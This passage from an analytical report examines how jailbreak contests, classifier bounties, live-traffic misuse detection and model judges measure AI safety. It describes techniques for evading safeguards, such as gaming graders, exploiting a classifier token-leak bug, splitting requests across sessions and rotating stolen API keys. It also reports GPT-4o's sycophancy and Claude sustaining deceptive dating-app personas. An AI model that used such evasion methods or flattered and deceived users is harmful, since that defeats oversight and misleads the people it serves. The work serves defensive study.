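But real attempts are not independent, and the error can go either way. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in 5% of scenarios and never in the rest, which still averages 0.5%. Someone who makes 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario then has only about a 5% chance of breaking it, instead of 39%, because extra attempts don't help in scenarios that can't be broken. The Arena had some of this unevenness, since nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the main scenarios.

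Attackers also learn, which has the opposite effect. An attacker who finds an attack that works will reuse it, and its chance of working again is far above 0.5%. When the organisers reran successful attacks on Claude and GPT models, each against the model it had originally broken, at least half worked again. The formula is therefore a reasonable way to show that small success rates matter, but it is a poor forecast of how any particular attacker will do.

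In a larger contest in 2025, the success rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per attempt or per session. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, for $171,800 in prizes. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, including at least once against every model for every target behaviour. That is about 3.4% of attempts, but the published overall rate is 12.7% because the organisers divided by user sessions, which presumably often contained several attempts. Indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in the chat in 5.7%. The 27.1% is not comparable with the Arena's 3.2%, because the Arena counted attempts, required concealment, and used different models and scenarios. The organisers also warn that the rate for OpenAI's o3 may be too high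 because the model was added late, when participants had probably already refined their attacks on others.

### Bounties on safeguard classifiers

Anthropic's bounties have a narrower purpose, to test whether anyone can find a universal jailbreak that gets past a set of classifiers. In the first one, participants received ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the jailbreak got the model to answer. An answer counted if an automated grader found that it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic told participants how the system worked and usually allowed one retry after feedback.

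Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The participants submitted 113 reports. Nine contained answers to more than six of the ten questions, and none contained answers to all ten. When the grader required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report contained acceptable answers to more than five.

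This was a strong result, but the system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which made it unsellable. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but they tested it with automated attacks rather than another bounty of the same kind.

The best reports mostly exploited the grader. Some participants reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless. Others got the model to write very long answers, which collected points through volume. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens, or fragments of text, after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count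 this as a failure of the classifier. The distinction wouldn't matter to an attacker, however, and the researchers accept that testers need to examine the surrounding software as well.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He argued that a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues reply in effect that a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable, detailed help with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This is only an illustration, because real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult. Willison's point is stronger for an attacker who already knows some of the steps and so needs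 help with fewer. Anthropic published the partial results, so readers can apply a different standard.

Anthropic opened the next trial to the public. Its web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent a combined total of roughly 3,700 hours making more than 300,000 attempts over seven days in February 2025. They tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

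The two trials differed in more than openness, so their results don't show that opening the trial to the public was what exposed weaknesses the invited group had missed. The questions had changed, and participants in the public trial could submit answers to the automated grader repeatedly. Anthropic also announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, which may have attracted more skilled people or persuaded them to persist. Anthropic notes that a real attacker would get less feedback and that, in live use, the company could update the classifiers during an attack. It left them unchanged for the trial to give participants a stable target.

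Later bounties produced enough data to compare several designs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four systems. The paper classes a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The last column shows how many jailbreaks got answers to all eight.

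| Classifier system | Queries by red-teamers | High-risk jailbreaks | High-risk jailbreaks per million queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
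| The version built for production | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

Participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks for the oldest design, and 100 hours on the one for the second design. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak. That system refused 0.05% of production traffic, while the first prototype had to refuse almost half of its traffic to get a similar result.

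The evidence that the production system is also more robust than its predecessors is weaker than the table may suggest. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. If the jailbreaks arrived independently, there would still be one or none about 12% of the time. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut them for less complete ones. Some participants may therefore have stopped looking for, or reporting, attacks that got answers to only six questions. The last two systems were tested under the same rules, but their counts of five jailbreaks and one are too small to be strong evidence of a difference in robustness.

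Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The zero in the table therefore means only that bounty participants found no universal jailbreak, not that the system had none.

### Which findings the programmes of 2026 reward

Anthropic's main safety bounty, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, but only if it reveals detailed information about biological threats. This restriction follows from the argument that novices would need help with a whole series of steps. It also means the bounty provides almost no evidence about fraud, harassment or any other subject. Accepted participants get free access to a version of the latest model with its current classifiers.

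Cyberattacks fit that argument less well, because a single working exploit can do damage. When Anthropic announced on 30 June 2026 that Fable 5 would return the next day, it also announced a separate programme on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for companies, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks for review. The announcement doesn't limit submissions to universal jailbreaks, and it mentions no reward. Anthropic also proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, since a broad call for reports will bring in many minor ones.

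Anthropic runs another bounty for the security of its systems and user data. It pays only for reports detailed enough for staff to reproduce the problem. This condition makes sense for ordinary software, where the same steps usually produce the same fault, but it would be awkward for jailbreaks, because the same attack may work on a model one time and fail the next.

Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reports that OpenAI raised its top reward in November 2026 to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws and planned a joint testing effort with outside researchers. Because security rewards like this one are not payments for jailbreaks, raising them may bring in more reports of software flaws without producing more evidence about how easily users can misuse the model.

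Gray Swan's latest contest rewarded prompt injections instead. It opened in October 2026 with the relaunch of the company's Arena platform and was the largest so far, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. Kahn reports that the organisers released new scenarios each week until early November. Participants could use AI agents but had to direct them personally, and anyone who ignored a misbehaving agent would be disqualified. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said the company also watches for agents that try to break out of the test environment.

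### How this evidence goes wrong

A few people usually supply most of the attacks. In the 2026 Arena, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of attempts, submissions and successes. When the organisers grouped nearly identical attacks, the largest group had worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and all 63 of its attacks came from one person. If that person hadn't taken part, several models would have looked safer. Statistical intervals for the success rates don't account for this reliance on a few people, because they treat attempts as independent when many came from the same person using the same idea. The organisers give intervals of less than half a percentage point for each type of agent, but a different group of 464 participants could easily produce rates outside them.

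Contest participants tend to put their effort into whatever the rules reward. Paying for the number of successes encourages them to repeat an attack that works, while paying only for the first success encourages them to move on. Participants in Anthropic's first bounty were paid once an answer reached half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to seek a more harmful one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced more powerful attacks. Some people also took part for reasons other than the prize. Cunningham and colleagues excluded users whose requests the classifiers rarely blocked, because those users may have been using the free access for ordinary work. Including their queries would have made every system look harder to break.

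A bounty with no successful reports is the hardest result to interpret. The system may be strong, few people may have tried to break it, or the people who could break it may have spent their time on other work. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its first classifier bounty, or about $20 per estimated hour of work, and the public trial paid about $15 per hour. Those averages are low for skilled security work, and most participants would have earned even less because a few winners took large shares.

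When a contest or bounty turns up no successful attacks, the result is more informative if the organisers report how much effort went into the search. By the rule of three, a crowd that finds no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours could still be capable of finding one about every 580 hours. That bound applies to people with the same skill and tools, and the experts outside Anthropic's bounty had more skill than most participants and better tools.

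A claim that nobody has found a jailbreak is hard to use without a record of how much effort people put into looking for one. Anthropic wrote on 30 June 2026 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Expert red-teamers had been working on the model, but the public had been able to use it for only three days before the suspension.

The number of attackers may also be shrinking. Fredrikson told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than tricking chatbots did, and that fewer people are able and willing to do it. Gray Swan's online community has stayed at about 15,000 members, but he said it would have shrunk if the company hadn't worked to keep it together. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates to attract new people. If it fails to replace the experts who leave, its contests could record fewer successful attacks each year even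 if the models stayed as easy to break.

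## Finding attacks in live traffic

Most people who attack a released product want to stay hidden, unlike people who enter a contest or claim a bounty, who want the organiser to see their attacks. The developer has to find the hidden attacks among millions of ordinary conversations without knowing how many there are.

### From a conversation to a confirmed attack

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads for the company's investigators: detection tools, the enforcement team, partners who share intelligence, and public information. Before a lead counts as a confirmed attack, investigators review the activity to work out what the person was doing and, if the evidence allows, who it was.

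Classifiers supply some of the first leads. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on misuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a case from May 2026. Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The classifier blocked every exchange about the proposal, which a benchmark would have recorded as a success. Investigators kept going because the research was worrying and the application said it would take place at a military institute. They linked the request to a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developer had also built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic might have missed this much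 larger operation if it had stopped at the block.

In many attacks, no single conversation looks bad enough to block, so investigators group conversations by account, and group accounts by shared features such as network addresses or the format of their requests. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, with a program that always requested 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts. Investigators can easily search for a pattern that regular once someone has noticed it.

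The number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of attackers. One account in Anthropic's report belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Those accounts could have belonged to far fewer than 832 people, or to more.

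Searching for known patterns doesn't reveal new ones. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for discovering new patterns without having staff read conversations. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. The system discards groups that contain too few users, and analysts see only the descriptions of the rest. Anthropic reported that Clio had exposed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. The minimum group size protects privacy, but it also makes Clio unlikely to reveal an attacker who does something unique.

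Human reviewers have trouble too, because the same text can serve a good purpose or a bad one. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have helped with either medicine or weapons. Investigators have to infer what a user intends, whereas a contest judge knows in advance which action counts as a success. Users sometimes reveal their intent themselves. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts in an influence operation that asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how the operators tried to avoid detection.

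Other leads come from people who never see the developer's traffic. OpenAI told Anthropic about an operator who had returned to its platform after a ban, and Anthropic then independently found a campaign of fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, tipped Anthropic off about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits WhatsApp with the lead that exposed a scam network in Cambodia. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts that overlapped with hacking groups already known to two security firms. Someone had reportedly used the email address behind one account to send phishing messages. Outsiders like these see the scam message or phishing email when it reaches a victim, while the developer may have seen only a request to improve someone's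 English.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is an attack. That makes 100 attacks. A detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. The share of its flags that are real is:

attacks caught ÷ (attacks caught + false alarms) = 95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

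If each flag takes five minutes to review, the service needs about 105 people working eight-hour days to read them all, and each person will find roughly one attack a day. Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, only 1% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would alone raise that share to nearly 9%.

A developer can also add a second stage, where a slower, more thorough model checks only what the first detector flagged. Suppose this model flags 90% of the real attacks it receives. The table shows how much the results then depend on how many false alarms it also flags.

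| Stage | Attacks still flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Second stage keeps 1% of false alarms | about 86 | 100 | 46% |
| Second stage keeps 10% of false alarms | about 86 | 1,000 | 8% |

The 10% row may be more realistic. If the first detector wrongly flags a security teacher's question, the second is likely to flag it too, because both respond to the same words. The second stage also misses some attacks, so the service now misses 14 or 15 a day instead of 5.

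Grouping conversations by account can work even better. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from a million accounts with ten conversations each, and five attackers make the 100 attacks in 20 conversations each. The developer reviews an account only if the detector flags at least three of its conversations in a day. If false alarms occur at random, an ordinary account has about a 1 in 8 million chance of being flagged three times in a day, so reviewers would see a wrongly flagged account about once every eight days. Reviewers would almost certainly see all five attackers.

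False alarms are concentrated in certain accounts, however. Suppose that 100 of the accounts belong to toxicologists, security researchers and other people whose work sounds dangerous, and that the detector wrongly flags 30% of their conversations. About 62 of these accounts would then reach three flags on a given day. Reviewers would have 67 accounts to examine, five of them belonging to attackers. They could manage that in a day, unlike 10,000 conversations, but the same toxicologists would keep coming up for review unless the developer recorded having cleared them.

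Attackers can also evade the rule by spreading their attacks across many accounts. If a hundred accounts each made one attack, each would get at most one flag, and the rule would catch none of them. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, with nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time.

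These calculations assume that the developer knows how many attacks there are, but in practice it knows only how many it has confirmed. If it confirms 95 a day, the true number is 100 if its methods catch 95% of attacks, but 950 if they catch 10%. The developer could read a random sample of the conversations that the detector didn't flag, but in the example only 5 of those nearly 10 million conversations are attacks, so a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain none. By the rule of three, finding none would still be compatible with 3,000 missed attacks a day. The developer can instead send known attacks through its system and count how many the detector catches, but this measures the detector's performance only on attacks somebody has already found.

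### How three operations came to light

Anthropic found a weapons project in Yemen through its own investigations. A group in the north of the country was using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to write guidance software for a rocket, and had plans for longer-range missiles. Its members hid what the software was for and divided the work among many sessions so that no single one revealed the purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why it had failed.

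Anthropic doesn't give a start date, but the project had clearly been running long enough to move from software to a field test. Public jailbreak benchmarks would have been little help. The one from Timm and colleagues, for example, covers explosives but not guidance software, and much of the code that steers a rocket resembles code for a civilian drone. Alongside the report, Anthropic's red team developed new evaluations of conventional weapons work. These measure how well models can do such work, whereas the group exploited the safeguards' failure to recognise it.

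In a second case, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played the person behind about three-quarters of the profiles. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas, which exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged users to keep talking. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any single exchange. Claude stayed in character in nearly every conversation Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

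A benchmark that scores answers one at a time would have found few failures here, since playing a character is a permitted use. The harm came from what the users didn't know. Most of the studio's accounts belonged to networks that resell access to Claude, which Anthropic often catches by looking for account abuse, without needing to judge the conversations. Anthropic measured a two-week period, but the apps may have run for much longer.

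Cato Networks, an outside security company, uncovered the third operation. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the company's research on a Russian-speaking criminal who calls himself Trim. On 31 March 2026, Trim posted a Claude Opus jailbreak tutorial on a Russian-language forum. By 21 June, he was advertising a finished product there that scanned websites for weaknesses and combined Claude Opus 4.8 with the Chinese model GLM-5 and 14 conventional scanning tools. The tutorial had been on the forum for 16 weeks when Mascellino's article appeared.

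Trim said he bought access to Claude from a reseller for $4. The account in Anthropic's records may therefore have been somebody else's, and anyone monitoring it would have had to distinguish his requests from other people's. Cato's evidence has a different weakness, because it comes from a criminal's advertising. Trim claimed a 90% success rate for one of his techniques, but he had an incentive to exaggerate as a seller, and he didn't say how he counted successes.

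Standard tests cover some of what Trim's product did. Several benchmarks include requests for help with cyberattacks, and the automated attacks in the study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 targeted the version of Opus he used. But these tests send requests to one model at a time. Trim's tutorial recommended other models for cases where Claude refused, so even if Claude had refused every such request, his product might only have been somewhat worse.

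It is hard to tell from such cases how quickly developers find misuse, because Anthropic chose them for being notable or new and says that they aren't typical. In one case, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites. Anthropic says that it stopped this operation early, before the sites found a real audience. But the sites had shown a visible sign of coordination on 11 September 2025, when they published near-identical articles within three minutes of each other. The report covers operations stopped from December onwards, so by these dates at least eleven weeks passed between that sign and the ban.

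### What a developer's traffic leaves out

Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The public had access to Fable 5 for only about two months of the report's period, which ended in August 2026. Attackers skilled enough to get past Fable's safeguards may also be able to avoid detection.

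There is better evidence that the safeguards drove some people away. Staff at the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Fable and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, explicitly because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. A researcher working on dangerous strains of bird flu could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked the subject on the stronger ones. Anthropic would see the same drop in attacks on Fable whether the attackers had stopped or moved to a competitor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) similarly observes that attackers may use different models at different points in their work.

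Developers don't see how people use open-weight models on their own machines. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic could ban the consultant but couldn't switch off the system or see how the service uses it. The group in Yemen had also built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude.

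Stolen access hides attackers in a different way, because the developer has their conversations but attributes them to the wrong person. A French-speaking activist attacked political parties, media organisations and think tanks for a month using only API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Programs use these keys as passwords to reach a model, and his software rotated among them so that his requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

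The developer also can't see what happens to an attack's output once it leaves the platform. To find out whether anyone read the fake news, Anthropic had to rely on public sources and data from other companies. Most of the influence operations it found drew little or no genuine engagement, which it could not have learned from the conversations alone.

### The dispute over keeping conversations

A developer can group requests only if it still has them, or can still analyse them, when it looks for a pattern. Many business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, since 9 June 2026 those customers have had to allow 30 days of storage to use Fable 5 or models of similar ability. The change didn't affect consumers, whose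 conversations Anthropic already kept.

Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work, and a spying or extortion campaign may consist of steps that each look routine. OpenAI agrees about the problem. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

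To limit the intrusion, Anthropic bars its staff from reading stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain cases, such as after an automated system has flagged it, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

The main objection is that many customers aren't free to accept such terms, however careful the developer is. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that compulsory storage conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and with their promises to the people they serve. A law firm has to protect privileged material, and a bank may have to tell its own customers about every new company that holds their data. Logging who reads a document doesn't help if no outsider is allowed to read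 it. Stored data can also leak, or a court can demand it.

An investigation can uncover real misconduct and also expose the victims' private data, as one case in Anthropic's misuse report shows. Anthropic discovered that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, was secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude. One customer, an engineer who believed he was using Kimi, sent requests containing internal code and working passwords from several major Chinese companies. He had never agreed to send anything to Anthropic, but Anthropic examined his requests and described them in a public report.

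Anthropic knew that the storage rule would be unpopular. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks but said that it posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI instead announced Private Safety Processing on 19 August. Its automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests while the content stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity but can't read the conversation.

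Anthropic then relaxed its data retention rule. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system in which monitoring data can stay in the customer's own cloud account. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called this a reversal, less than three months after the rule took effect. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models released in November 2026, still requires 30 days of storage by default, but lets eligible customers use Fable with zero retention until the new system is ready. Classifiers still check those customers' requests as they arrive, but for now Anthropic has given up analyzing their stored conversations, a step it called essential in August.

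Both new systems protect privacy by separating the automated search from the human review, which makes the results less useful as evidence about safety. In the earlier example, fewer than 1% of the first detector's flags were real attacks, and only people who read the conversations could tell which ones. A developer that receives only a category and a severity level can count flags, but it would need customers to report which ones were real attacks. OpenAI makes this reporting optional, so the customers who do it may not be representative.

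Who should receive an alert depends on who the attacker is. A bank is well placed to investigate if a thief is using its stolen credentials, but an alert to a customer who is the attacker would tip them off. The platform for life-science researchers used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and its users continued to reach Claude through zero-retention partners after Anthropic's first round of bans. OpenAI's design handles malicious customers better because OpenAI itself receives a limited signal and can act on it. Anthropic restricts its system to eligible customers and says it can withdraw the temporary zero-retention option in response to misuse.

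### Why user ratings are a poor safety signal

A developer can collect user ratings, such as ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down, without anyone reading the conversations. These ratings may not reliably reveal unsafe behaviour, because OpenAI's experience in spring 2025 suggests that they can rise when a model gets worse.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company considered this a safety concern, partly because of the possible effects on users' mental health. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

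*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations didn't catch the model's sycophancy before the release. Some human testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", although OpenAI had asked them to focus on tone and style and hadn't told them to look for sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, users rated the update well. OpenAI trusted the ratings over the testers and released the update.

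Ratings had also helped cause the problem. During training, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model towards those that score highly. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which weakened the main score that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The A/B test was therefore a poor check on the training, because both rewarded answers that pleased people at the time.

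When misuse is deliberate, ratings may be higher for harmful answers than for refusals, because a user who jailbreaks a model wants the harmful answer. Many victims never rate anything, such as the person who receives a phishing email the model wrote for someone else. A user whose agent has obeyed a hidden instruction may think it did a good job.

Written complaints were more useful than ratings, since users' complaints drew attention to the GPT-4o update within days. They worked quickly because the update affected ordinary conversations across the whole service, so many people encountered the change at once. Almost nobody has a reason to complain about an attack that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and the attacker is the person most likely to notice it.

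## Labelling an attack: whether it succeeded and how serious it is

Contest entries, bounty reports and flagged conversations are unconfirmed until someone judges whether the attack worked and how much harm it makes possible.

### Checking that an attack works

The checker starts by repeating the attack. A model's output varies randomly between runs, so one failed rerun doesn't show that the attack doesn't work. If an attack works 20% of the time, the checker needs 14 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The checker also needs to use the same model version, settings and safeguards as the original, since the developer may have updated a classifier after the report came in.

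It is also worth sending the plain request, without the jailbreak, the same number of times. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open-weight model, using 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. They sampled 50 answers per request at a high randomness setting, and at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the earlier comparison, the best jailbreak scored 88% on that model and most of the others scored less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from asking many times.

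Some of those requests were also barely harmful, such as one asking how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, might break it in seven, and clearly wouldn't in two. The earlier comparison had reported success rates above 80% in this category as evidence that jailbreaks bypassed OpenAI's ban.

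A checker therefore needs a written rule for which answers count as failures, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies seldom publish one. Precision isn't enough. They point out that a rule that counted every answer containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe would be perfectly precise. The rule also has to suit the harm, since accuracy matters a great deal in instructions for a weapon but not at all in a racist insult.

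For dangerous instructions, the rule should separate a failure to refuse from an answer that is useful to an attacker, because a model can stop refusing and still give steps that are vague, wrong or invented. StrongREJECT, a benchmark from 2024, helped to establish this distinction by scoring how specific and convincing an answer was as well as whether the model refused. Both labels are worth recording, because a developer repairing a model's refusal training needs to know about every failure to refuse, while a regulator assessing the danger to the public will care more about the useful answers.

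### Programs, models and people as judges

When success means that an agent took a particular action, such as sending an email, a program is the most reliable judge because it can check the log. The Arena's organisers therefore mostly relied on programs for this part of the task. Programs are much less reliable at judging text. For example, a program that searches for refusal phrases will count any answer without one as a success, even if the answer is gibberish.

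Language models can cheaply judge whether thousands of answers contain harmful detail, but their error rates can be large. The judge in Timm and colleagues' benchmark missed 23.6% of successful attacks. Wan and colleagues' eight judges gave success rates that differed by a factor of four on the same outputs, so under any single definition of success, at least some of those rates must have been far off.

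A judge's errors also depend on the responses it is grading. Chouldechova and colleagues collected several examples from other studies. Claude 2.1 gave safe responses of an unusual kind, which two judges often mistook for harmful ones, though they rarely made this mistake with other models. Jailbreaks that add strings of nonsense characters may make a model invent things, and common judges sometimes count the inventions as successful attacks. One team's classifier counted replies containing only special markers as successes until the team filtered them out. Researchers have also found that model judges can favour their own outputs.

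Human experts are the usual standard for evaluating other judges. They can tell whether a chemical procedure would work, which a general-purpose model judge may not be able to do. But they are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes too. When a study compares a model judge with human labels, the model is marked wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with a mistaken label.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

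If a tester knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, the tester can correct the success rate. The rate at which the judge flags answers comes from real failures it catches and harmless answers it wrongly flags:

observed rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

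Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and clears 97% of harmless outputs, so its false-alarm rate is 3%. It flags 5% of a sample. The true rate is then:

(0.05 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.02 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.3%

In a sample of 1,000 outputs, about 23 would be real failures. The judge would correctly flag about 21 of them and wrongly flag about 29 of the other 977. More than half of its roughly 50 flags would be wrong, even though it would label about 97% of the outputs correctly.

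This judge overstates true rates below about 23%, because there are so many harmless answers to misclassify, and understates rates above that. A true rate of 80% would appear as 72.6%. Without correction, a strong model and a weak one will therefore look closer together than they are.

When failures are rare, the corrected rate is very sensitive to the estimates of the judge's errors. Suppose the 3% false-alarm rate comes from 200 harmless outputs, six of which the judge wrongly flagged. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. The corrected failure rate would be about 4% at the lower end and negative at the upper end, where false alarms alone could explain all the flags. For a model that seldom fails, it is better to have people read all 50 flagged outputs, plus a random sample of the rest to look for failures the judge missed.

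A judge's error rate on one set of answers may not apply to another. If the judge used by Timm and colleagues had missed 23.6% of successes on every attack, an attack that worked on every request would have appeared to work on about 76% of them, barely over the 75% they required for a universal jailbreak. Yet 385 of the expert's 500 attacks on Grok 4.5 met that threshold. The judge probably misses fewer successes when an attack works well, perhaps because the answers are more complete.

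This problem can distort a ranking of models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe answers, compared with 90% and 30% for the second model. The first model therefore appears to fail 46% of the time and the second 60%, so a reader would conclude that the first is safer. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, so Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to report a judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack method.

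### When two success rates can be compared

Even a perfect judge would not make all success rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues treat each published rate as an estimate of the chance that an attack succeeds, given a definition of success, a range of harmful requests and a set of conditions for the attacker. If two studies differ on any of these, they are estimating different things, and larger samples won't make their rates comparable. The researchers liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Medical reviewers would reject that comparison, but its equivalent is common in jailbreak research.

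A reader can't always detect the mismatch, because many papers don't explain how they counted. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests on new models, states the rule next to the result. On its chemical weapons benchmark, the chance that a single attempt breaks the model is 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models faced the same benchmark, so the comparison is reasonable as long as the judge is about equally accurate on each. These figures aren't comparable to the Arena's 0.5% to 8.5%, despite the similar range, because the Arena measured how often people could hijack an agent without its reply revealing the attack.

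Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The index rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. That is a sensible goal for someone choosing a product, but the index, like any single safety score, can hide quite different faults.

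Chouldechova and colleagues don't require a success rate for red-teaming that aims only to show that a failure is possible, since one confirmed example is enough for that. The developer still has to decide how urgently to respond to the failure.

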